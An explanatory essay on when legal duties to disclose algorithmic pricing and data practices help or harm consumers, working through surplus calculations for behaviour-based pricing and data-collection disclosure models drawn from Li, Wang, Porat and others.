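# When Disclosure Rules for Algorithmic Decisions Help or Harm Consumers

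## What firms may have to disclose, and how the effect on consumers is measured

A transparency mandate is a legal duty on a firm to reveal something about an algorithm it uses to make decisions about people. The algorithm, which may be a short list of rules or a model fitted to millions of past records, takes in data and returns a price, a product ranking, a credit score or a shortlist of job applicants. American lenders, for example, have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). More recently, New York State has required online sellers to say when they have personalised a price, and in August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission moved towards a similar duty for retailers (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*).

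Economists study the effect of a disclosure duty by comparing an opaque regime, in which the people affected cannot observe the firm's algorithm or data practice, with a transparent regime, in which they can. The result depends a good deal on what the firm reveals and to whom.

### What a rule can require

The lightest duty is notice, which requires the firm to tell people that an algorithm took part in the decision, for example with a label beside a price. Notice costs little to give, but a buyer learns little from it because the label is the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price. People's reactions are also hard to predict. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a paper on crowdfunding, reviews earlier work on AI labels and concludes that their effect varies with the platform, the task and users' prior expectations. On short-video platforms, a label can even make people more willing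 to engage, particularly if they think the AI is capable.

A rule may also cover the algorithm's data, which can mean the records used to build the model or the facts about a customer that the model uses to set that customer's price. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the records used to build generative AI and sorts disclosures by what the firm has to hand over. At the lower level, the firm describes where the data came from, whether they include personal information, how it cleaned them and under what licence it holds them. At the higher level, it gives access to the data, which may mean a yes-or-no answer about a single item, a sample, or the whole set. A person who reads only the description can learn that a dataset includes personal information, but not whether it includes theirs. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap"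 for this kind of mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires.

The general logic of an algorithm is its objective, the inputs it uses and the weight it gives each one. A firm can disclose this logic in outline, as a list of main factors, or in detail, down to the source code. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes European practice as a balance between disclosure and trade secrecy. The affected person may learn the categories of data, the main factors, the model's purpose and the role of automation, while the firm keeps the full code and exact parameters secret.

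Finally, a rule can require reasons for an individual decision. A firm can describe its general logic before making any decisions, but it can give reasons only afterwards. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) finds both forms in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) says a person might use the reasons to understand the decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. A counterfactual explanation serves the last use most directly, because it states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, such as an income 3,000 dollars higher. The explanation level measures how complete the reasons are, as the share of the decision that the firm explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each explanation also reveals a little of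 the firm's general logic, so a website that pools thousands of them could reconstruct much of it.

### Who reads it

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object to treating an algorithm as simply disclosed or not disclosed, and ask to whom it is disclosed. A person affected by a decision can use the disclosure to correct a wrong entry, improve their finances before applying again, or take their business elsewhere. They can also game the algorithm by changing the data it uses without changing what it is meant to measure. Rivals can copy a design they did not pay to develop, or improve on it, and if the algorithm sets prices, they can adjust their own prices in response. A regulator mainly wants to know whether the firm obeys the law, and has no reason to game the algorithm or copy it.

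A firm can't easily disclose information to only some of these readers by publishing it, because applicants and competitors can read whatever the public can. A firm can instead show its code in confidence to an agency or an outside auditor, and a court can limit disclosure to the opposing side's lawyers and experts. But these intermediaries may have interests of their own, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to how auditors' work is funded.

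Commentators disagree about how much the people affected by an algorithm should see. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), an essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert, distinguishes "audit transparency", which is disclosure to regulators, from "operational transparency", which is disclosure to the people the algorithm evaluates. Talbert would withhold operational transparency when people have strong incentives to beat the algorithm, they can work out how its inputs affect the result, and it measures something other than the outcome it is meant to achieve. Credit scoring meets all three conditions. Once people began to understand how scores worked, an industry grew up to raise them without making borrowers more likely to repay. Talbert concedes that people who know less will find it harder to challenge a decision, and would still give them notice, the general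 categories of data and a way to appeal.

Cofone and Strandburg, by contrast, treat disclosure to the public as the ideal, and they suspect that firms often exaggerate the danger of gaming because they benefit from secrecy. Which view is right for a given market depends on how much people there gain and lose, and economists have a standard way to add up those gains and losses.

### Consumer surplus, profit and total welfare

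Suppose one seller offers a product that costs nothing to produce, such as a downloadable map, and each person wants at most one copy. A person's valuation is the most they would pay for it. Valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the population has size 1. At a price p, everyone with a valuation above p buys, which is a share 1 − p of the population, so profit is p(1 − p). Profit is largest at p = 1/2, where half the people buy and profit is 1/4.

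Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay, added over all buyers. In this example, the buyer with the highest valuation gains 1/2 and the buyer with a valuation of exactly 1/2 gains nothing. The average gain among buyers is 1/4, and half the population buys, so consumer surplus is 1/8. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit, or 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. Consumer surplus is also half of profit in the more general case. The formulas in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026) imply that a single seller with no production costs who faces demand of a − bp charges a/(2b) and earns a²/(4b), which leaves consumer surplus of a²/(8b).

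Total welfare would have been 1/8 higher, at 1/2, if everyone had a copy of the map, since copies cost nothing to make. That 1/8 is the value that people with valuations below 1/2 would have got from the map. Economists call it the deadweight loss.

If the seller instead learns every person's valuation from data and charges each person exactly that, everyone buys. This is the extreme form of personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same product based on data about them. Profit rises to 1/2. Total welfare rises by 1/8, also to 1/2, while consumer surplus falls from 1/8 to zero. A rule that returned the seller to a single price would restore the consumer surplus but lower total welfare by 1/8. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, treat this conflict as a core issue in the regulation of pricing algorithms, and say that competition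 authorities may need to clarify whether they are supposed to protect total welfare or consumer surplus.

Cruder data can leave both the seller and consumers better off than under the single price. If the seller sees only whether a person's valuation is above or below 1/2, it still charges the upper group 1/2. The most profitable price for the lower group is 1/4, at which half of that group buys. These extra sales add 1/16 to profit and 1/32 to consumer surplus.

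*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that when a single seller gets extra information about its buyers, any split of the gains can result from some division of buyers into groups, provided that three conditions hold. Consumer surplus must not be negative, profit must be at least what a single price would earn, and the two together must not exceed the most that trade can yield. In the map example, consumer surplus can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/4. The outcome is even less certain with several sellers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026) argues that information which lets a monopolist take more from its customers may lead rival sellers to compete harder for customers who are close to switching.

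The same subtraction works for borrowers and job applicants. A borrower's gain is what the loan is worth minus what it costs, and an applicant's gain is the wage minus the effort and expense of getting the job. Time and money that people spend on gaming an algorithm count as losses.

### Equilibrium and commitment

In the map example, only the seller had a real decision to make. When several people's choices depend on each other, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no firm or consumer would gain by changing only its own choice.

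A buyer values a product at 1 and must spend 1/4 on travel to the only shop that sells it, where the price is visible only on arrival. Once the buyer has paid for the trip, the seller does best to charge 1. The buyer foresees this and stays at home. This is an equilibrium because a buyer who travelled anyway would lose 1/4, and a seller who cut the price would sell no more, since nobody outside the shop would know. Both would be better off with a sale at 1/2, but a non-binding promise of that price would not persuade the buyer to travel, because the seller would gain by breaking it.

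The seller lacks commitment, which is the ability to bind itself to a course of action in a way that others can see and believe. If it could post a price that the buyer reads before setting out, and the law held it to that price, the trip would be worth making. A disclosure duty can help because it makes a firm's policy visible and penalizes lying about it. But disclosure is not always enough, because a firm that has to reveal its current algorithm may still be free to replace it later.

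The gain from commitment does not necessarily go to the buyer. A seller free to choose the posted price would choose 3/4, which leaves the buyer no better off than staying home once the cost of travel is included. Total welfare rises from 0 to 3/4, but consumer surplus does not change.

### Counting the firm's response

Judging a disclosure mandate requires accounting for how the firm will change its algorithm in response, as well as what consumers will do with the information. In one version of the map seller example, the seller can tell only whether a valuation is above or below 1/2, and charges 1/2 or 1/4 accordingly. Suppose a new rule makes the seller reveal which data put a person in the lower-price group, and anyone can imitate those data without expense or effort. Everyone then qualifies for the price of 1/4, so consumers benefit greatly if the seller leaves its prices unchanged.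 But the seller can no longer learn anything about valuations from the data, so its best response is to charge everyone 1/2.

| Situation | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1/2 or 1/4, by group | 10/32 | 5/32 | 15/32 |
| After the rule, old prices kept | 1/4 for all | 6/32 | 9/32 | 15/32 |
| After the rule, seller sets its price anew | 1/2 for all | 8/32 | 4/32 | 12/32 |

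With the old prices held fixed, the rule appears to raise consumer surplus from 5/32 to 9/32. Once the seller adjusts its prices, consumer surplus falls to 4/32, below the original 5/32. The people who lose are those with valuations between 1/4 and 1/2, who are priced out. A calculation that holds prices fixed cannot detect this loss. This result relies on the strong assumption of free imitation, and the loss may be smaller or absent where imitation is difficult or impossible.

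A similar reversal can occur under a rule unrelated to algorithms. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) models a German reform that restricts how petrol stations may raise their prices. Drivers gain if the reform leaves expected prices unchanged, but lose if it raises them. Prices may rise because a station that sets a low price now gives up some freedom to charge more later, so it may start high instead. Prices in Germany appear to have risen after the reform, which makes a gain for consumers unlikely, according to the paper.

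Firms can also respond to a disclosure rule by changing very little. Shen and colleagues warn of an enforcement gap, where nobody checks that disclosures are accurate. They also warn that developers may comply without really changing what they do. A mandate that firms respond to in this way changes neither prices nor surplus.

### The ordinary case for disclosure

People who favour disclosure usually begin with how it helps individuals. Someone who knows that a shop uses personal data to set prices can look elsewhere, and someone who knows why a bank rejected their application can fix the problem. Cofone and Strandburg include investment in education and better financial habits among the possible benefits of disclosure. A surplus calculation includes these benefits to the extent that they change what people buy, borrow or earn. However, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020)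 warns that people who learn which factors count may end up no better off.

Disclosure also helps to expose errors and bias. Amazon found in testing that a program it had built to screen CVs put women at a disadvantage, which an outsider could hardly have discovered without the company's help. In the Netherlands, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families who received childcare benefits, and officials relied on the results because they had no further insight into them. A duty to explain decisions gives firms a reason to examine their own systems before somebody else does. But the explanation has to give the real reasons for a decision. Otherwise, a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic could give an innocuous reason instead.

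Consumer surplus measures only part of the effect on consumers. If a bank wrongly refuses a borrower who would have repaid, the value of the lost loan counts toward surplus. But surplus gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it, so an algorithm that shifts money from women to men, or from poor buyers to rich ones, can leave both consumer surplus and total welfare unchanged. The economist Glenn Ellison's lecture slides, *Monopoly* (2022), accordingly list equity among the other possible costs of monopoly, separate from deadweight loss.

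Another, weaker argument for disclosure is that it can increase trust. If disclosure makes people confident enough to use a service that is good for them, the benefit appears in what they buy. But Aula and Erkkilä (2024) point out that selective disclosure can also give users a false sense of security, so that they trust a service more even though they have less reason to.

The argument from dignity is that a refused applicant is owed reasons, even if those reasons change neither the outcome nor anything the applicant does next. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in India, reports the view that people need some minimum understanding of their surroundings to make real choices, and that they can challenge a decision if they can see the grounds for it. Consumer surplus and total welfare do not measure whether people receive the reasons they are owed. They also do not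 cover the Dutch families, who were dealing with a public authority and were not buying anything. A mandate that lowers consumer surplus may therefore still be worth having, but its defenders have to say how much surplus they would give up for it.

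## A seller that must say whether it prices by purchase history

A shop that records what each customer buys can charge returning customers one price and new customers another. Economists call this behaviour-based pricing, and shoppers usually cannot tell whether a particular shop does it. In 2012 a bill in the US Congress, the E-STOP Act, proposed that online merchants disclose whether they used personal information to charge people different prices, and New York now requires a similar notice. Li, Li and Wang (2020), in *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing*, modelled a similar disclosure duty and found that it raises the seller's profit but lowers consumer surplus and total welfare. This result depends a good deal on what the model assumes buyers expect.

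### The model

The model extends the map example to two sales periods and to a product people buy repeatedly, such as a film rental. Each person wants one rental in each period and values both equally, and nobody discounts the future.

Before the first period, the seller decides whether to spend an amount F on a system that tracks purchases. In the first period, it knows nothing about individual customers and charges everyone the same price. In the second, it can charge previous buyers a different price from everyone else if it has the system, but otherwise must again charge a single price.

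Without tracking, the seller charges 1/2 in both periods. Profit is then 0.5, consumer surplus 0.25 and total welfare 0.75, each twice the figure in the map example.

Li and colleagues compare a transparent regime, in which the law makes the seller reveal whether it has bought the system, with an opaque regime, in which buyers see only the first price. In both regimes, buyers know F, perhaps from press or industry reports, and understand that a purchase today may raise their price tomorrow.

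### Why a seller seen to track customers loses money

Suppose buyers can see that the seller tracks them, and let v be the lowest valuation at which anyone buys in the first period. In the second period, the seller knows that returning customers have valuations of at least v. If v is at least 1/2, the most profitable price to charge them is v, so a buyer with valuation v gains nothing from the second purchase. Those who waited have valuations between 0 and v, and the most profitable price to charge them is v/2. So a buyer with valuation v who waits gains v/2 in the second period.

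Buying at the first price p is therefore worthwhile only if v − p is at least v/2, so v must be at least 2p. At a first price of 0.3, only people with valuations above 0.6 buy, although everyone with a valuation above 0.3 would gain from the rental itself. At a first price of 0.5, nobody buys.

This reluctance is an example of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because acting now gives the other side a reason to demand more later. Economists also study it in regulation, where a firm that performs well one year may face a tougher target the next.

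The seller can only soften the ratchet effect by lowering its first price. At a first price of p, it earns p(1 − 2p) from first-period sales, 2p(1 − 2p) from returning customers and p² from new ones, before paying F. The total, 3p − 5p², is largest at p = 0.3. Returning customers then pay 0.6 and new ones 0.3, and the seller earns 0.12 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.45. That is a tenth less than the 0.5 it would earn without tracking, so a seller whose choice is visible does not track, even if the system is free.

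### What happens when buyers cannot see the choice

In the opaque regime, a seller that promises not to track has a reason to break the promise. Suppose buyers believe the promise and the first-period price is 1/2, so everyone with a valuation above 1/2 buys. A seller that has secretly installed the tracking system can then keep charging these customers 1/2 and offer the others 1/4, which adds 1/16, or 0.0625, to its profit, as in the map example. Its first-period profit does not fall, because buyers have seen only the price they expected.

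If F is above 1/16, the system costs more than it brings in. Buyers can work this out for themselves, so they believe that the seller does not track. The high cost therefore acts as a commitment not to track, and the outcome is the same as under disclosure.

If F is below 1/16, buyers have no reason to believe a seller that charges 1/2. The seller can become believable by cutting the first price. At a first price p below 1/2, the people who do not buy have valuations between 0 and p, and tracking would let the seller charge them p/2 and earn p²/4. A lower first price reduces this gain because fewer people are left and their valuations are lower. Tracking is not worthwhile if p²/4 is at most F, so p can be no higher than 2√F. If F is 0.04, the seller has to cut the price to 0.4. It could also convince buyers with a very high first price, but at this F that price would be about 0.91, and hardly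 anyone would buy.

The cut reduces profit more as F falls. At F = 0.04, the seller earns 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with the cut, compared with 0.41 by tracking. At F = 0.01, the first price would have to fall to 0.2, for a profit of 0.41, while tracking would earn 0.44. The two options are equally profitable when F is (7 − 2√10)/45, or about 0.015.

Below 0.015, then, the seller tracks. Buyers expect this and hold back just as they would if they could see the system, so the prices are again 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The seller would be better off if buyers believed a promise not to track, but they wouldn't.

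### What disclosure changes

With disclosure, the seller can show that it does not track, so it no longer needs to prove this by cutting its first price, which returns to 1/2.

| Regime | Cost of tracking | First price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | any | 0.5, no tracking | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Opaque | 0.01 | 0.3, with tracking | 0.44 | 0.325 | 0.765 |
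| Opaque | 0.04 | 0.4, no tracking | 0.49 | 0.305 | 0.795 |
| Opaque | above 0.0625 | 0.5, no tracking | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At F = 0.04 and without disclosure, 60% of the population buy in the first period and gain 0.3 each on average, for a total of 0.18. Consumers gain another 0.125 in the second period, when the price is 1/2. With disclosure, consumers lose 0.055 and the seller gains only 0.01. The remaining 0.045 is the value of first-period rentals that no longer take place.

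When tracking costs the seller F = 0.01, consumers under the opaque regime gain 0.20 in the first period. In the second, returning customers gain 0.08 and new ones 0.045. No buyer does worse than under disclosure. A person with a valuation above 0.6 pays 0.3 and then 0.6, or 0.9 in total for two rentals, compared with 1 at the single price under disclosure. People with valuations between 0.3 and 0.6 buy once, at 0.3, and are also better off. Total welfare is higher under the opaque regime, even after subtracting the cost of tracking.

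Consumers do best when F is at the 0.015 threshold, where the first price falls to about 0.245 and their surplus reaches 0.41. The seller's profit is then at its lowest, about 0.435. So cheaper tracking technology can hurt the seller and help its customers, as long as the customers suspect the seller of tracking them.

The mandate works as a commitment device for the seller. Li and colleagues assume that without government oversight, the seller cannot credibly disclose whether it prices by purchase history. They expect that a seller able to choose its level of transparency would always prefer the highest. If that is right, sellers should welcome a disclosure law.

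### Buyers who never suspect tracking

The results so far assume that buyers foresee tracking and hold back from buying because of it. The results change if buyers purchase whenever the price is below their valuation, without considering the next price. The figures below are calculated from the same model with F = 0, and Li and colleagues do not report them.

Everyone with a valuation above the first price p now buys. If p is at least 1/2, the seller charges returning customers p again and offers everyone else p/2. Its profit is 2p(1 − p) + p²/4, which is largest at p = 4/7, where it also equals 4/7. With a first price below 1/2, the seller would earn at most 9/16, which is slightly less. First-period buyers, 3/7 of the population, gain 9/49 over the two periods. Those who buy only in the second period pay 2/7 and gain 2/49. Consumer surplus is 11/49, about 0.224, and total welfare is 39/49,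 about 0.796.

Disclosure now helps consumers, raising their surplus from 0.224 to 0.25. It still lowers total welfare, from 0.796 to 0.75, because the seller stops offering a discount to people with low valuations. People with valuations above 4/7 each gain 1/7, while those with valuations between 2/7 and 4/7 lose. The seller's profit drops from 0.571 to 0.5, so it would oppose the law.

The seller tracks unsuspecting buyers as long as the tracking cost F is below 1/14 (about 0.071). If F is also above 9/196 (about 0.046), the seller spends more on tracking than the value tracking adds to trade, and disclosure then raises both consumer surplus and total welfare.

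Real populations contain both kinds of buyer. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, solve the same two-period problem for a mixture of the two when tracking is free. Their revenue figures for populations with only one kind of buyer, 4/7 and 0.45, match the ones above. They find that the seller changes strategy abruptly when about 63% of buyers are forward-looking. Below that share, it charges a high first price aimed at unsuspecting buyers, and above it, a low first price aimed at forward-looking ones. The consumer and welfare figures in this table are further calculations based on their equilibrium.

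| Share of buyers who foresee tracking | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 0.224 | 0.796 |
| 20% | 0.531 | 0.255 | 0.786 |
| 40% | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.721 |
| 70% | 0.439 | 0.342 | 0.781 |
| All | 0.450 | 0.325 | 0.775 |

Consumer surplus under secrecy does not rise steadily with suspicion. When suspicion is at 40%, the first price is still about 0.57, and forward-looking buyers refuse it unless they value the product above 0.80. They miss many worthwhile purchases without forcing the price down. A rule that made this seller charge a single price of 1/2 would raise both consumer surplus and total welfare. When suspicion is at 70%, the first price is only about 0.27, and the same rule would reduce consumer surplus by 0.09.

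These comparisons assume that disclosure leads the seller to stop tracking, but the seller may not stop if unsuspecting buyers ignore the notice. Under Patel and colleagues' revenue formula, tracking earns more than 0.5 when fewer than about 37% of buyers are forward-looking, so in that range a seller whose notice goes unread would keep tracking.

### Do buyers hold back?

*Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024) provides the best direct evidence, from an online experiment with 1,207 American participants. Participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after a purchase and fell by $1 after a refusal. Participants learned that a round was their last only when they reached it, so Porat could compare people who had a reason to hold back with people who had none.

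In the first round, participants did not measurably hold back from buying. In the second, after they had seen the price change once, 45% of those in their final round bought the card, compared with about 29% of those who expected to continue. The effect was larger in a group that had read a short notice saying that their purchases might change later prices, with purchases 20.5 percentage points lower than among people in their final round. When the price was no higher than the value they put on the card, 55% of the group that read the notice still refused it, compared with 24% of people in their final round without the notice.

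So people can learn to hold back, as consumers do in Li and colleagues' model, and disclosure encourages it. But even the group that received the notice did not hold back in the first round, when the ratchet effect has to operate in a two-period model. Porat adds in a seminar abstract from HKU Law (2025) that participants held back less than a rational-choice model predicts. The experiment also made disclosure more likely to affect behavior, since participants had to view the notice and prices moved right after each decision. Real shoppers seldom see such a clear link between what they bought and what they pay.

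Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, found similar behaviour with survey data. Their participants knew that a statistical model would set a price from their answers about personal characteristics, and they manipulated those answers, more successfully when the survey was closely related to the product. A buyer who can't see how a piece of data relates to a price is therefore likely to act more like an unsuspecting buyer.

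Sellers' behaviour is a weaker clue. Li and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission study in which 80% of sampled websites that collected consumer information gave no clear notice of it or did not ask for consent. Sellers with mostly unsuspecting customers earn more by tracking them than by charging a single price, so one would expect these sellers to be secretive. But a seller with suspicious customers may also stay silent if it thinks they would not believe a denial, so secrecy isn't proof that customers are unsuspecting.

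No participant in either experiment acted as a seller deciding whether to track, so neither experiment tests the other half of the argument. Li and colleagues call for research on whether consumers read a low first price as a sign that a firm does not track them.

### Other assumptions

Even with forward-looking buyers, the model can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose F = 0.03 and the first price is 0.3. If buyers expect no tracking, everyone who values the product above 0.3 buys. Tracking would then bring in only 0.0225, which is less than F, so the seller does not track. If buyers expect tracking, only those who value the product above 0.6 buy. Tracking then brings in 0.08, which is more than F, so the seller tracks. In both cases, the buyers' expectation is correct. Li and colleagues assume that buyers expect no tracking when both equilibria exist, because that equilibrium gives the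 seller its highest profit and is also the one chosen under another standard selection method.

The cases in their appendix let us work out the opposite choice, where buyers always hold the more suspicious belief. The seller then keeps tracking until F reaches 0.04 instead of 0.015. Consumers get at least 0.325 whenever F is below 1/12, so disclosure still hurts them. But at F = 0.03, total welfare is 0.745 under secrecy, slightly below the 0.75 under disclosure. Within this model, the finding that disclosure hurts forward-looking consumers is therefore more robust than the finding that it lowers total welfare.

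The largest gap in the analysis is competition. Li and colleagues could not solve a version with two sellers, because each would have to guess whether its rival tracks. They argue that the temptation to track in secret would remain, because a firm that did so would know more than its rival in the second period and lose nothing in the first. This supports the idea that competing firms would track or distort their prices, but it does not establish how disclosure would affect consumers, who might also gain from firms competing for each other's customers.

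Li and colleagues also relax the assumption that buyers know the system's cost, F. If the system may be either free or costly and only the seller knows which, a low first price no longer rules out tracking, but buyers still take it as a sign that tracking is less likely. They are then less inclined to hold back from buying, so the seller still has a reason to lower the first price.

Tracking may have a use besides pricing, as when a barber remembers how a customer likes their hair. If returning customers value such a service at 0.05, the formulas imply that the seller tracks if F is below about 0.040 and has to cut its first price if F is below about 0.0875. Being able to offer the service can hurt a seller whose choice is hidden, because customers have more reason to suspect it of tracking, but it can't hurt a seller whose choice is visible.

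A seller that deals with new generations of customers may not need a disclosure law to convince them that it doesn't track purchases. If shoppers can learn what it charged other people, for example from a price-tracking website, they can stop trusting it once they catch it tracking. Li and colleagues argue that a patient enough seller would then charge 1/2 and not track, even if tracking were free. In that case, a disclosure law would add nothing. But if each shopper sees only their own price, a patient seller tracks however high F is, because it pays for the system once and uses it on every later generation.

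Stable valuations also matter because they make an early purchase so revealing. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that the ratchet effect can eliminate the gains from dynamic pricing even when valuations persist only partly. The effect need not appear, however, if people who value one purchase highly tend to value the next one less, or if the goods are substitutes. In either case, a seller might have no reason to stop tracking purchases when a law makes the tracking visible.

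### Disclosure compared with a right to erase data

Drawing on law and economics, Porat (2026) similarly warns in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms* that mandatory disclosure of behaviour-based pricing may reduce total welfare, even though it narrows the gap between what buyers and sellers know. Porat also argues that rights to erase data or opt out of its collection could raise welfare, even though they widen that gap.

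In a 2025 review for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar writes that buyers who know a seller prices by purchase history can refuse early offers to get a lower price later. Sellers respond by, among other things, raising early prices. Some consumers then pay less and others more. The first price also rises in Li and colleagues' model, but because the seller has given up tracking and no longer has to win over reluctant buyers.

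The case for erasure is that people who can delete a purchase have less reason to refuse a good offer for fear of a higher price later. Participants in two other groups in Porat's experiment could stop the algorithm from using a decision, and in both groups they were more likely to do so in rounds when they had bought the card. People who withheld their data in the second round also bought more often than people who had only the notice. Porat treats this difference as only suggestive, because the people who chose to withhold data may have differed in other ways.

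Li and colleagues' model gives a less favourable result. If hiding from the seller costs almost nothing, everyone hides, tracking becomes useless, and the price is 1/2 in both periods. Consumers get 0.25, the same as under disclosure. The first price had been low because consumers were reluctant to buy, so a tool that removes their reluctance also raises that price. Unsuspecting buyers would gain from getting 0.25, but they are the least likely to use such a tool.

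A seller might also respond to the deletions. The algorithm in Porat's experiment left the price unchanged when a participant withheld a decision. A real seller could notice that people mostly delete records of purchases, and treat a missing record as a sign that the customer had bought.

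## A seller that must say how much customer data it collects

Customers can falsify their data as well as withhold it. The travel site Orbitz steered Mac owners towards pricier hotels, and a browser plugin can make a Mac look like a PC. Some Uber riders request a fare and turn it down to seem more sensitive to price. Li and Li (2023), in *Beating the Algorithm*, model a seller whose customers can disguise themselves this way, and find that requiring the seller to disclose how much data it collects raises profit, consumer surplus and total welfare. Both researchers also worked on the purchase-history model, in which disclosure lowers consumer surplus and total welfare, so the opposite results must come from different assumptions.

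### The model

One seller offers a product that costs nothing to make, and each buyer chooses how much to buy. At a price p, a high-demand buyer buys H − p units and a low-demand buyer buys L − p. L is at least half of H, so low-demand buyers are never priced out. The example below uses H = 3 and L = 2, with equal numbers of each type in a population of size 1. Buyers value each extra unit less than the one before, so a high-demand buyer's surplus is (3 − p)²/2 and a low-demand buyer's is (2 − p)²/2.

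The seller first chooses the scope of its data collection, ρ, which is the probability that it has data on any given buyer. A wider scope costs it nothing. Each high-demand buyer then decides whether to spend c to make their data look like a low-demand buyer's. The seller then looks up each buyer, finds a high-demand record, a low-demand record or no record, and sets a price accordingly. In the transparent regime, buyers know ρ when they decide whether to disguise themselves. In the opaque regime, they must guess it, and in equilibrium they guess correctly.

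If disguise were impossible, the seller would charge 1.5 to buyers with a high-demand record, 1 to those with a low-demand record and 1.25 to the rest. Its profit would rise steadily with ρ, from 1.5625 with no data to 1.625 with data on everyone, so it would collect as much data as it could.

### Why hidden collection leads to disguise

Suppose disguise costs 0.6, and the seller promises to collect data on only 69% of buyers. If high-demand buyers believe the promise, none of them will disguise themselves, for reasons explained below, and the seller earns 1.605. But it could earn 1.625 by secretly collecting data on everyone, because buyers can't react to data collection they don't see. The seller has the same incentive whenever it promises to collect data on fewer than all buyers, provided that some high-demand buyers remain undisguised. It therefore collects data on everyone whatever it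 promises, and buyers expect this.

A high-demand buyer who expects the seller to have their data can pay a price of 1.5 and get a surplus of 1.125, or pass as a low-demand buyer. Passing as a low-demand buyer would give a surplus of 2 at a price of 1, before the cost of disguise. Disguise is worthwhile because the gain of 0.875 is more than its cost of 0.6.

The seller knows this too. A low-demand record may now belong to either type of buyer, and the most profitable price for the mixed group is above 1. As more high-demand buyers join the group, this price rises and disguise becomes less rewarding. The process stops when about 40% of high-demand buyers disguise themselves and the price is 1.14, because disguise then gains a buyer exactly the 0.6 that it costs.

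So high-demand buyers end up with a surplus of 1.125 whether they disguise themselves or not, the same as if disguise were impossible. Low-demand buyers, who don't disguise themselves, pay 1.14 instead of 1, which reduces their surplus from 0.5 to 0.37.

### Why visible collection makes the seller hold back

When buyers can see ρ, the seller has to consider how much disguise its data collection will provoke. Disguise helps a buyer only if the seller has data on them, so the expected gain at the undisguised prices is 0.875 × ρ. When ρ is 0.6/0.875, or 69%, this gain equals the 0.6 cost of disguise, and nobody disguises themselves. A higher ρ would give the seller more records, but some high-demand buyers would start to falsify theirs. Li and Li show that the seller would lose more from the false records than it would gain from the extra ones, so it stops at 69% even though data are free.

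The seller chooses ρ = 8c/((H − L)(3H − L)) when this is below 1. Li and Li could derive the formula only for markets where the share of high-demand buyers is under a certain limit, which is always at least five-sixths.

The figures below follow from their formulas.

| | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers covered by data | 100% | 69% |
| Share of high-demand buyers in disguise | 40% | 0% |
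| Price for a low-demand record | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Profit | 1.589 | 1.605 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.746 | 0.842 |
| Total welfare | 2.336 | 2.447 |

Both types of buyer gain on average, but the 31% of low-demand buyers whom the seller has no data on pay 1.25 under disclosure, more than they would under secrecy. Total welfare rises only because high-demand buyers stop spending 0.12 on disguise, since the value of trade falls very slightly.

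The benefit of disclosure to consumers depends on the cost of disguise. It is largest, at about 0.16, when disguise costs 0.41. Disclosure changes nothing if disguise is free, because the data are then worthless in both regimes, or if disguise costs more than 0.875, because nobody uses it in either regime. A ban on collecting data would do more for consumers than disclosure, giving them 0.906.

As in the purchase-history model, buyers ignore a seller's statement about its data collection unless the law punishes lying. Li and Li's example is the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a firm's global turnover, whichever is greater. If a seller could prove its statement some other way, it would disclose voluntarily, because disclosure raises its profit.

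The law would also have to require sellers to disclose more than the types of data they collect. Li and Li cite the retailer Target, which says in its privacy policy that it collects purchase histories, returns and location data. Customers can learn from such a list which data the firm may hold, but not how likely the firm is to have worked out what they would pay. If they can't judge that likelihood, the seller still has a reason to build a system that makes it as high as possible.

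### When cheaper disguise hurts buyers

Li and Li warn that tools that lower the cost of disguise, and public programmes that teach people to use them, can harm consumers. When the seller has data on everyone, lowering this cost from 0.875 to 0.41 reduces consumer surplus from 0.813 to 0.703. Low-demand buyers pay more because the seller raises the price for anyone who appears to have low demand. High-demand buyers are no better off, because that increase cancels what they save on disguise.

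When disguise costs less than 0.41, every high-demand buyer already uses it and the seller charges everyone 1.25. The price cannot rise further, so consumers keep whatever they save on disguise. Their surplus climbs back above 0.813 once disguise costs less than about 0.19, and reaches 0.906 when disguise is free. A tool that makes disguise somewhat easier can therefore harm consumers, while one that makes it almost effortless can help them.

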